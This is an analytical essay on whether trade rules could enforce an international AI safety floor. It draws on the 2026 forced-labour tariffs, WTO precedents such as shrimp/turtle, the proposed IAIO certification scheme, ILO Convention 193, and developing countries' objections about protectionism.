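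The court heard arguments on 30 September. The businesses challenging the tariffs include the spice importer Burlap & Barrel and the watch importer Collective Horology. They say the government did not properly establish its case against dozens of countries, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). Law360's *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told* reports that their lawyer told the judges USTR's report was not enough to justify the tariffs. A later filing argues that the report does not meet the law's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*.

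The argument about evidence looks more promising than the one about pretext. Section 301 gives USTR wide discretion, and judges may be reluctant to rule on the President's motives. But USTR has to show that each practice is unreasonable and burdens American commerce. Murphy thinks forced labour clearly can meet that test, but says the report gives evidence for only some countries and industries, not for all 60 economies. Twenty-two state attorneys general also oppose the tariffs.

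No ruling had appeared by early December 2026, so importers were still paying. Murphy expects the case to end up in the Supreme Court.

### Brazil's case at the WTO

Brazil also challenged both new US tariffs on its goods at the WTO, which circulated its request for talks on 30 July. According to *Brazil initiates dispute over additional duties imposed by US* (Raja, 2026), Brazil says that the United States broke the most-favoured-nation rule by charging other countries less for the same goods, and that it exceeded the maximum tariffs it had promised in the WTO. Brazil also says the United States should have used the WTO's procedure instead of judging Brazil unilaterally.

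The talks did not settle the dispute. On 24 November WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government can block the first request for a panel but not the second, so Brazil should get one eventually.

According to *Can Brazil's WTO Complaint on the Section 301 Tariffs Avoid Being Undermined* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026), Brazil is likely to win its first two claims but probably not its third. The old GATT exception for prison-made goods is unlikely to help the United States, because these tariffs apply regardless of who made the goods.

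Winning a WTO case may not get the tariffs removed. The United States can prevent the WTO from authorising retaliation by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil has prepared for this with a law that lets it retaliate anyway if a panel has upheld at least part of its complaint and the other side has appealed to a body that cannot hear the case. Brazil must first give 60 days' notice. The retaliation can include suspending intellectual property rights, but it cannot exceed the harm to Brazil's trade.

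Even a complete victory might not end the extra tariffs for long. On 25 November USTR published 14 reports from another Section 301 investigation, into excess manufacturing capacity, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog. The reports could provide grounds for new tariffs that a ban on forced-labour goods would not remove.

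## How could trade rules enforce an AI safety floor?

The American tariffs of 2026 charge exporters for gaps in their governments' laws. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the proposal closest to a social clause for AI. The proposal would also penalise exporters for such gaps, but an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify the states whose laws are good enough. Certified states would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified states, and would not sell those states the specialised chips that AI needs.

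### What would the organisation certify?

Civil aviation is one of the main models for the proposal. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't ban airlines itself, but the US aviation regulator can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. A government whose airlines want to reach the biggest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

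The IAIO would likewise certify states rather than companies or individual models, an approach called jurisdictional certification. It would check whether a state had written the standards into its law and could enforce them. Checking enforcement matters because states have often ratified ILO conventions and then ignored them.

Trager and colleagues sketch a standard with three licences:

- A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 operations. It would describe the training data and hardware to its regulator in advance, and the developer or an outside evaluator would test the model for risks.
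- Companies that train large models would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

National regulators would deal with the companies. The states that host the leading developers would be unlikely to let international inspectors in, because a foreign inspector who examined a frontier model closely might learn how to build one. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The scheme leaves out military and intelligence systems, which rival governments may fear most.

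The proposal describes the import rule in more than one way. One version covers "relevant AI products", which could mean only chatbots and other software. Another requires that "any AI involved in product development" come from a certified state, and so could cover almost anything a modern company makes.

A few states could start the scheme without waiting for the rest. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest beginning with "just a few major players", whose trade rules would give other states a reason to join. By contrast, campaigners for a WTO social clause in the 1990s needed a consensus that included the countries they wanted to discipline.

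### Why would members enforce it?

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. This would probably fail as the ILO's appeals over Myanmar did, with each state leaving enforcement to others. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

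An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Ten states hold certificates, one large and nine small. Each small state's AI trade is worth 60 with the large state and 5 with each of the other small ones. One small state then stops enforcing its safety rules and loses its certificate. If a second small state keeps trading with it, the second state keeps trade worth 5 but breaks the conditions of its own certificate, which puts at risk trade worth 95 with the eight remaining members. So the second state cuts off the offender, even if it doesn't care much about AI safety.

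Trager and colleagues say that this reverses the usual collective-action problem. Governments normally have to cooperate to punish a rule-breaker, but here they would have to cooperate to change the international rules if they wanted to avoid punishing one.

The same arithmetic can also make the scheme collapse. If the large state leaves, a small state can stay certified and keep trade worth 40 with the other eight, or follow the large state out and keep trade worth 60, so it leaves. The next small state then has trade worth 65 outside and 35 inside, which is an even stronger reason to leave. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade, which might reduce the strong version to the basic one or end the agreement. They think only a few markets are big enough to do this. In AI, though, the big markets are also home to the leading developers, so these are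 the states it is most important to bind.

The automatic penalty also shifts the political dispute to the earlier decision on whether to withdraw a state's certificate. Members that would lose trade have reason to lobby against withdrawal, particularly if the state is an ally.

Experience elsewhere gives the idea some support. Trager and colleagues point out that parts of international shipping regulation already require enforcement in national law, and they cite research that found treaties with trade or finance penalties the most likely to achieve their aims. Their figures on results are harder to interpret. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain part of this. Compliance with the Financial Action Task Force, which lists states with weak controls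 on money laundering, rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Money laundering is hard to measure, so it is unclear whether compliance has reduced it.

### Proposals that withhold chips

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 have mostly taken up the chip half of this plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest with its "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participating countries would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. This resembles conditional market access, but the excluded state would lose a supply of chips rather than a market for its exports.

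*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international council to set common export rules, which national authorities would enforce. Violators could face fines, lose export privileges, or lose access to suppliers of chip design software and updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of restricted countries and an international authority that issues export licences, but warns that such an arrangement may not survive if a member later decides to break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also keep the chip supply chain within a small group of countries. This matters because the threat to withhold chips works only while few countries can make them.

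None of these proposals seems to repeat the ban on goods made with uncertified AI. One likely reason is that chips are physical objects made in few factories, so governments can control them at the border much more easily than they can control the use of a model.

Even chips are hard to track after they are sold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such controls rely on governments being able to verify who uses a chip and for what, detect chips that reach the buyer through a third country, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. The controls provide none of these abilities. The IAIO's data centre licences would help with rented computing, but only in certified states.

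### What could a customs officer check?

Suppose a carmaker in a certified country uses an AI model from an uncertified country to design a lighter door hinge. Engineers test the design, and a factory makes the hinge out of ordinary steel. The car then arrives at a port in another certified country.

Under the broad version of the import rule, the customs officer should turn the car away. The officer can check where the car was assembled, which tariff category it belongs to and whether it has its safety approvals, and can ask for a declaration of every AI model the manufacturer used. But inspecting the steel hinge will not show whether the declaration is true.

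AI that is still inside the car is easier to check. If the car has a driver-assistance system, the importing country can require the manufacturer to name the developer, hand over technical records and let specialists examine the software. But a developer in a certified country might take a freely downloadable model that was trained in an uncertified country and train it further. The proposal doesn't specify which country such a model counts as being trained in.

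The broad rule would also cover AI use by the carmaker's suppliers. Hundreds of suppliers make the parts of a car, and any of them might use AI to write code or plan a production line. If the rule set no minimum level of AI involvement, it could bar the car because someone at the carmaker asked a chatbot one question about steel.

Trager and colleagues discuss chain-of-custody auditing, which the Forest Stewardship Council uses for wood. A certified plank looks the same as any other, so every company that handles the wood must hold a certificate and keep records. They add that engineers can mark digital files and show whether anyone has tampered with them.

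Wood is easier to audit than AI because companies use it up. If a sawmill buys 100 tonnes of certified logs and sells 300 tonnes of certified planks, an auditor can see that something is wrong. A company can use an AI model to help design one hinge or a million without creating a discrepancy like this. A digital mark on the design file is useful only while it stays attached, and the steel hinge made from it doesn't carry one.

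Forced labour is also hard to trace, but a worker can describe what happened in a cotton field, and a union or campaign group can pass that account on. An engineer who used an uncertified AI model, by contrast, has no reason to complain and may not know where the model came from.

The importing country would therefore have to rely on company audits and heavy penalties for false declarations. Suppose the uncertified model saves the carmaker $2 million a year and auditors catch one false declaration in 20. The penalty would need to exceed $40 million to remove the incentive to cheat. A penalty that large might deter a big carmaker, which has assets to seize, a reputation to protect and employees who could report the cheating. It would be less effective against a small foreign supplier that downloaded the model for free.

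The comparison with aviation doesn't extend to products that were designed with AI but don't contain it. A regulator that bans an airline can see whether its aircraft land, and it doesn't try to ban products designed by the airline's past passengers. A workable import rule would probably have to cover only AI sold directly to customers and AI that remains inside a product.

### Would the import ban break WTO rules?

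Trager and colleagues think their trade restrictions are at first sight compatible with WTO law. That seems too optimistic for the ban on goods. Requiring a certificate that depends on the exporting state's laws probably breaks the most-favoured-nation rule, so the ban would have to qualify for one of the treaty's exceptions.

The nearest precedent is a 1952 dispute over a Belgian levy. Belgium charged 7.5% on foreign goods bought by its public bodies if the goods came from countries whose employer-funded family allowances did not meet Belgian requirements. The labour ministry decided which countries qualified, so this was a small version of jurisdictional certification. Norway and Denmark complained, and a GATT panel's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952) found that once Belgium had exempted six countries, it had to exempt the same goods from every other GATT member, whatever family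 allowances that member had.

The precedent isn't completely secure. The panel thought the legal issues made a "very definite ruling" difficult, and *Belgian Family Allowances and the challenge of origin-based discrimination* (2005) reconsiders whether the panel correctly understood the word "unconditionally" in the treaty. But any state that failed to get an AI certificate would still cite the precedent.

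#### Does it matter how a product was made?

WTO rules on discrimination compare "like" products. To decide whether products are alike, judges have looked at their physical properties, their uses, consumers' tastes and their tariff categories. According to Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021), judges had not treated production methods that don't alter the finished product as a separate test of likeness. Two steel hinges with the same shape and strength are alike in most obvious ways, even if a certified model designed one and an uncertified model designed the other.

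Many lawyers conclude that a rule about such methods is illegal unless an exception covers it. Howse and Regan disagree, and point out that this view comes largely from two 1990s GATT panel reports on tuna and dolphins, which governments never adopted. Charnovitz (2002), in *The Law of Environmental 'PPMs' in the WTO*, also finds that WTO law doesn't prohibit rules about production methods.

Their arguments would support a rule about how a company trains its model more strongly than they would support the IAIO ban. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, repeats Charnovitz's distinction between rules on how a firm makes something and rules on the exporting government's policy. The IAIO ban depends on government policy, so a careful developer in an uncertified state couldn't satisfy it by running better tests.

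#### Shrimp and turtles

The most useful case on the exceptions began with an American law to protect sea turtles, as Howse (2002) explains in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*. The United States required its own shrimp boats to fit nets with a device that lets turtles escape. In 1989 Congress also banned imports of shrimp caught with methods that harm turtles, unless the US government had certified the exporting country. A country could qualify if it had a comparable programme or if shrimp fishing in its waters put no turtles at risk. The State Department at first applied the law only around the Caribbean, but an American court ordered it to apply the ban worldwide. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand then challenged the ban at the WTO.

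The first panel held that no government could make access to its market depend on other countries' policies in this way, because exporters might face contradictory demands if every government could do so. In 1998 the Appellate Body rejected this reasoning and accepted that the law fell under an exception for conserving natural resources that can run out.

The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. The WTO's guide *Understanding the WTO* explains that the United States had given countries in the western hemisphere, mainly around the Caribbean, technical and financial help and a longer transition than it gave the Asian countries. *The WTO Appellate Body In Shrimp/Turtle* adds that American officials had applied a "rigid and unbending standard" without considering all the other steps exporting countries were taking to protect turtles. The United States changed how it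 applied the law, Malaysia challenged the changes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States.

So certifying foreign governments can be legal. An AI floor would address the panel's worry about contradictory demands better than the turtle law did, since all certified states would use the same standard. It would also have a clearer starting point than a labour clause in the treaty, which has exceptions for health and security but none for labour standards in general.

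The case also exposes a conflict in the IAIO plan. For a time, the American ban kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used the turtle device, and the Appellate Body counted this against the United States. By the same logic, certified states should probably admit a model from an uncertified state if it has passed equivalent tests. But if developers whose models pass can export without their state being certified, their governments have less reason to seek certification.

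#### Is the ban necessary?

The turtle law only had to relate to conservation, but an AI floor would more naturally rely on the exception for protecting life and health, which requires a measure to be "necessary". Trager and colleagues list four factors that WTO judges consider when deciding whether a measure is necessary, and applying them to an AI model gives very different results from applying them to a car.

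| Question | Ban on an uncertified frontier model | Ban on a car designed with one |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the aim? | Very, if the model could help someone make a biological weapon | The same |
| How much does the ban contribute? | A lot, if it keeps people from using the model | Little, because the car itself is no more dangerous |
| How far does it restrict trade? | It shuts out a state's AI developers | It could shut out much ordinary trade |
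| Is there a less restrictive alternative? | Perhaps testing the model itself | Banning the model but admitting the car |

A defender of the car ban would answer that it pressures the uncertified government to regulate its developers. The second tuna panel rejected measures that could work only by changing another country's policy, but the Appellate Body's turtle ruling makes that position hard to maintain, so the pressure could count as a contribution to the ban's objective. The importing state would still have to explain why banning the model itself was not enough.

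Trager and colleagues expect their controls to pass the test if the controls reduce the risks, partly because they would follow an international standard. This is plausible for the model but doubtful for the car, particularly if customs officers can't tell which cars the rule covers.

A measure that passes the necessity test must also not discriminate without good reason or be a "disguised restriction on international trade". A safety standard would risk failing these conditions if the state's own developers already met it and the deadline gave foreign developers too little time to comply.

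#### Security and technical standards

The security exception looks more generous because it lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But the part that would fit most AI restrictions applies only in war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. WTO rules restrict export bans as well as import bans, so a government would need an exception for either. It could more easily use the security exception to keep chips from a military rival than to keep out a friendly country's cars.

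The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules such as safety requirements, favours measures based on international standards. Trager and colleagues hope the IAIO would supply these standards. They would probably count as international only if the IAIO were open to every WTO member. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin protection scheme's rules as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards set by a club of a few allied states could be rejected for the same reason.

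It is also unclear how well the agreement fits AI. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* mentions competing standards, the lack of settled definitions, and the difficulty of regulating a technology that can change. A developer may update a model the week after its safety test, and the results may not hold for the new version.

### What if the AI is a service or a download?

Most people who use a foreign frontier model import no goods. They send questions over the internet to a computer abroad, which sends back answers. Chander argues that the WTO's services agreement covers this because it applies to services whatever technology delivers them, but Soprana finds some uncertainty about how rules from the early 1990s apply to AI.

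Under the services agreement, a country's duty to open its market depends on which services it promised to open. At least 77 countries made promises on data processing. Suppose one of them bans a foreign app that checks photographs of skin for cancer. The developer's government might argue that the app is data processing. Chander thinks a panel would more likely treat it as a medical service, so the promise on data processing would not cover it. A general-purpose model that gives medical advice, writes software and translates contracts would be even harder to classify.

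If a country has promised market access, judges may treat a complete ban as a quota of zero, which breaks the promise. A country that has made no such promise is freer to keep foreign AI out. But the services agreement's own most-favoured-nation rule generally applies even without a promise, so admitting AI only from certified states would still need a legal justification.

Treating AI as a service has one advantage for a safety floor, because rules about process are normal for services but controversial for goods. Governments license doctors and accountants because customers can't easily judge the quality of their work, and a rule requiring developers to test models before release resembles such a licence.

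Necessity also matters for exceptions under the services agreement. Chander imagines a country that bans insurers from using AI to decide claims. A foreign government could argue that the ban is unnecessary because Germany allows automated decisions but requires insurers to offer human review of a refusal. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain AI systems, could conflict with the agreements on services and technical barriers to trade.

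A certified state could enforce a ban on AI services without customs officers. It could order companies not to buy from an uncertified developer and tell app stores to remove that developer's products. Some people would get around the ban, but the developer would find it hard to run a large business there.

Downloaded models are the hardest case because anyone who has copied the file can run it on their own computers without contacting the developer again, and can rename or change it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a download counts as a good or a service.

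A government might prefer to tax uncertified models instead of banning them. The WTO's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which covered software, would have been an obstacle until it expired on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) suggests that few countries will impose such duties soon because of the practical difficulties. A tax would face the same tracing problem as a ban, and a percentage tax on a free download would raise nothing.

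Changing WTO law to allow an AI safety floor would require consensus, and developing countries blocked consensus on the social clause. A smaller group of members can sometimes go ahead without it. After the 2026 conference, 66 members decided to bring a separate agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves, according to the United States Studies Centre's *By the Numbers*. States that wanted an AI floor could do the same, but their agreement could not cancel the WTO rights of members that stayed out.

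### What is a WTO ruling worth without appeals?

The turtle dispute ended with a ruling that the American scheme was legal. A country enforcing an AI floor could not count on such a ruling today, because the loser can block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, unless both sides have joined the substitute appeal arrangement.

The value of a ruling therefore depends on which governments are in dispute. The European Union and China both belong to the substitute arrangement, so it could produce a final decision if the EU refused AI services from China. If the United States refused AI services from India and lost before a panel, it could appeal and keep its ban.

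This would let members of an AI floor enforce it without worrying much about WTO law, but they would also lose the protection that the law gives them. The WTO caps the retaliation it approves at the level of harm the ban causes. Without that cap, a state shut out of the American AI market might decide for itself how much to retaliate, and against which products. Brazil's law does set a limit, but other countries may not follow its example. And if an excluded state called the safety standard protectionist, the members could not point to a final ruling rejecting that claim.

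## Who would call an AI floor protectionism?

Only researchers have proposed an AI floor with trade penalties, so no government has had to vote on one. But governments' statements about AI rules in 2026 suggest who would object. Most of the developing countries that spoke seemed to fear exclusion from AI more than they feared safety rules. The United States has been at least as ready as any of them to call foreign technology rules unfair.

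### What did governments want at the UN?

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI models. They want testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of whether to create an international institution. These proposals cover most of an AI floor but do not include a trade penalty. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that, by the Norwegian government's count, 22 leaders backed the appeal at its launch.

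Two days later, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology. Pakistan now fears that rich countries will refuse to sell it AI, rather than refuse to buy its goods as it feared in the 1990s.

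Other governments spoke about AI in the General Assembly that week. Their main requests fall into four groups.

| Main request | Governments |
|---|---|
| Fewer rules, or later ones | Argentina, Nigeria |
| Freedom to shape their own AI industry | India |
| Access, skills or money | Bangladesh, DR Congo, South Korea |
| A say in common rules | Barbados, South Africa, Türkiye |

Only Argentina and Nigeria objected to a cautious approach as such. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised to avoid pre-emptive regulation and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. He opposes such rules at home too, so a fairer international floor would probably not persuade him. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia", though he accepted that people could use AI to wage war.

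The other requests are compatible with safety rules, but they would be hard to meet in different ways. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a floor designed by a few major players, which would not meet that condition. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, which a vote alone would not provide. DR Congo and South Africa both mentioned their minerals when they spoke about AI, perhaps as a reminder that the industry needs them.

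A speech at the UN commits a government to very little, and a request for money may only be a starting point for negotiation. Still, these speeches differ greatly from India's position in the 1994 trade talks, when it saw no merit in linking trade to labour standards.

### The Geneva talks and China's offer

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus, so developing countries agreed to annual talks on AI, although at the GATT they had once blocked even a study of labour standards. They had less to fear this time because the General Assembly cannot take away a country's trade rights.

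The statements in Geneva did not divide neatly into North and South. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights, while Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not. Access to AI was the most consistent theme. According to EJIL: Talk!, governments offered few ideas about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

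India's minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, endorsed human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. But he said the world must first close "glaring capacity gaps" if the Global South is to take a meaningful part in governing AI (ANI, *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva*, 2026). He also called the UN the right place to reach agreement. In September his senior colleague, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its goals.

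These positions suggest that India could sign a statement of principles but would resist a foreign body that certified its laws. In the 1990s India wanted labour standards left to the ILO, which had no trade penalties. Leaving AI standards to the UN would protect India in much the same way.

Campaign groups from the South went further than their governments. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two networks call for publicly owned computing power and for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase from climate agreements meaning that every state has duties but the richest have heavier ones. The networks complain about Chinese companies as well as American ones, and say that together these companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

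China presents itself as the alternative to exclusion. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that a year later, at an AI conference in the same city, China was offering developing countries training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

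A state shut out by a floor led by Western governments could turn to China for models, which weakens the threat of exclusion. By contrast, a Bangladeshi shirt maker that lost the American market in the 1990s could not easily have found another of that size. Complaints about Western gatekeeping also make the Chinese offer more attractive.

### American complaints about European rules

Rich countries accuse one another of protectionism too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

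The complaint predates Trump's second term. USTR warned in its reports for 2023 and 2024 that AI regulation could distort trade (Aaronson 2025, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*).

The EU's AI Act shows why a safety rule can look discriminatory even if nobody intended it to. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to disclose how they obtained, labelled and processed their data. It also requires a summary of the copyrighted material used to train foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. These duties apply to European developers too, but Aaronson points out that most of the models concerned are American or Chinese, so foreigners may see the rules as aimed at them.

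If a rule covers 20 companies worldwide and 18 of them are foreign, foreign companies will bear most of the cost even if the regulator treats all 20 alike. That imbalance is weak evidence of protectionism, because the industry's location explains it. The evidence would be much stronger if the regulator had set the size threshold just above its own country's largest developer.

European data law offers a closer precedent for jurisdictional certification. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose privacy laws the European Commission has judged adequate. Each of these decisions needs a proposal from the Commission, an opinion from the EU's data protection board and approval by representatives of the member states. By 2024 only 15 countries had passed. Aaronson accepts that the purpose is to protect privacy, but she thinks the system can still distort trade. An AI certificate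 that was equally hard to get would exclude most of the world, even if that was not its purpose.

The United States also accuses poorer countries of protectionism. Some governments require companies to store data inside their borders, and the Biden administration said such rules could be "disguised trade barriers". USTR's 2024 report listed seven countries with rules like these, including Bangladesh and Pakistan, which itself warns against gatekeeping in AI.

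American policy is open to the same objection. The United States has restricted chip exports and limited American investment in Chinese AI. American officials say the chip controls target military technology and are not meant to hold back China's economy, while Chinese officials call them discriminatory. China has ordered state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Only European organisations can use the supercomputing centres that the EU calls "AI factories".

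Aaronson calls these policies AI nationalism and finds that they mostly help countries that already have the largest technology companies. She does not measure how much trade they have diverted, and she describes her cases as selective and incomplete. Her cases still show why other governments would be suspicious of an AI floor. If the United States withheld chips from uncertified states, China would have good reason to ask how this differed from existing US policy.

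### The ILO's rules on algorithms

Convention No. 193, the ILO's 2026 treaty on platform work, is a rare case of governments voting on binding international rules for automated systems.

During the negotiations, employers argued that "regulating technology" was outside the ILO's mandate, would hold back innovation and could expose trade secrets. The United States and some other governments supported them, according to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026). Anyone who dislikes a rule can argue that it belongs elsewhere, as developing countries did in the 1990s when they said that labour standards did not belong in the WTO.

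The articles on algorithms survived, though in a weaker form. Employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several of them behind closed doors, as De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, recounts. De Stefano, a labour lawyer, assisted the workers' side. A state that ratifies the convention takes on these main duties:

- **Information (Article 13):** Platforms must tell workers, before hiring them, if automated systems will monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. They must also explain how far this affects working conditions and access to work.
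- **Responsible use (Article 14):** The state must see that platforms use these systems in a way that is consistent with fundamental labour rights.
- **Explanation and review (Article 15):** Workers can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that seriously harms their access to work. They can ask for a review if the system withholds their pay, suspends their account or dismisses them. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement".
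- **Personal data (Article 16):** Workers can ask to see, correct and erase the data that a platform holds on them.
- **Deactivation (Article 17):** Platforms may not close or suspend an account on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

If a courier's app suddenly offers her half as many deliveries, De Stefano thinks the platform should explain whether her ratings, her cancellations or something else caused the drop. But the courier may have no right to a review, because the convention guarantees one only for lost pay, suspension and dismissal. Bot Populi, a digital policy site, points out that ranking and task allocation may therefore not be reviewable.

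De Stefano argues that "human involvement" means a person must be able to reverse the decision, while Bot Populi warns that a narrow reading would let a manager simply approve whatever the algorithm decided. The convention does not require audits, and under Article 24, states are to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

#### Who voted against it?

The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted no, and 14 others abstained. Bot Populi lists Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom among the abstaining governments, and Derechos Digitales adds Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay. If each government's two delegates voted the same way, governments cast four of the eight votes against and 28 of the 36 abstentions.

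The governments that held back included some of the world's richest and several from the South, but most developing countries did not join them, so the vote did not follow the old division between North and South.

India's employer and worker delegates voted for the convention, but its government abstained, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. The government had argued that countries needed room to design rules for their own labour markets, and that early international commitments could constrain a fast-changing industry. India had about 12 million gig workers in the 2025 financial year, up from 7.7 million four years earlier. Shashi Tharoor, an opposition politician, called the abstention a "national disgrace", as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘National disgrace’: Shashi Tharoor attacks Centre over ILO gig workers vote* (2026).

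India does not oppose such rules in principle. Four of its states, including Karnataka and Telangana, already make platforms disclose some information about automated systems that monitor workers or affect decisions about them. The national government wanted to keep control of the rules, and Jaishankar asked for the same thing at the UN.

The convention was easier to accept than a social clause because it carries no trade penalty and binds only states that ratify it. It also helped that much platform work has to happen where the customer is, so a company can't move a meal delivery from Lima to Dhaka to escape Peruvian law. A frontier developer can move more easily, so the vote is a poor guide to how governments would treat an AI floor with penalties.

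### Who would bear the cost?

A social clause would have put most of its costs on poor countries' exporters. An AI floor would start somewhere else.

| | Social clause | AI floor |
|---|---|---|
| First to pay | Exporters in poor countries | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Main victims of low standards | Workers in the same country | People in any country, for some harms |
| What an excluded state loses | Markets for its goods | Markets for its AI, and perhaps its supply of chips |
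| What poor countries fear | Losing the advantage of cheap labour | Depending on foreign AI |

Frontier AI is concentrated in very few countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer AI chips. Most countries therefore have no local company that a rule for frontier developers would bind.

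Developers would pass on the cost of testing, so those countries would still pay something, but probably not much. If tests cost $50 million and a developer spread the cost over 500 million users, each would pay 10 cents. A long delay before a useful medical model reached those countries' hospitals could do them far more harm.

The penalties would affect far more countries than the safety rules. Under a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues propose, a country with no frontier developer could still lose access to chips if it lacked a certificate. To get one, it would have to write laws and train regulators for an industry it didn't have. Enforcement would burden such a country much more than the safety standard itself, so enforcement is the part most likely to be called protectionist.

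The floor's backers could answer the charge of protectionism by pointing to harm that crosses borders, provided they limited the floor to such harm. Countries with weak health systems might suffer most from a biological weapon made with AI's help, so they have their own reason to want tests. But many AI harms stay largely within one country. An algorithm that unfairly rejects job applicants in Brazil does little damage in Norway. If the floor also covered harms like that, Brazil could reply that the matter was domestic, as governments did over labour standards.

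Which country would be most likely to call the floor protectionism would therefore depend on who wrote it. The United States has already shown how it might respond to a European floor. China would probably see an American one as an extension of the chip controls. If the United States and China agreed on a floor, the complaint would come from countries that hoped to catch up with them.

### Could a floor keep latecomers out?

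Those countries would have a serious argument, because a rule that binds only a few very large companies today may bind many more later. Regulators often identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Suppose the threshold stays fixed and a training run at that level costs $100 million today, all of it for hardware. If hardware costs keep falling by about 30% a year, the rate Gomes cites, the same run will cost about $17 million in five years and $3 million in ten. A company in Lagos might be able to afford it by then, but it would need a licence that early American developers did not need when they were small.

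Regulators might also have to lower the threshold, since smaller models keep getting more capable. The EU already uses two thresholds. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, which brings heavier duties. It also treats training with more than 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose AI.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Most countries can't train a large model. Their institutions can either download a small one that runs on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign company. Restricting downloads would push them towards the foreign company. Some users would also turn to unofficial channels that regulators can't see, so the restriction might not improve safety.

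He answers the objection that AI is getting cheaper for everyone by arguing that using someone else's model cheaply doesn't give a country the ability to train its own. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years, but the computing power for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated.

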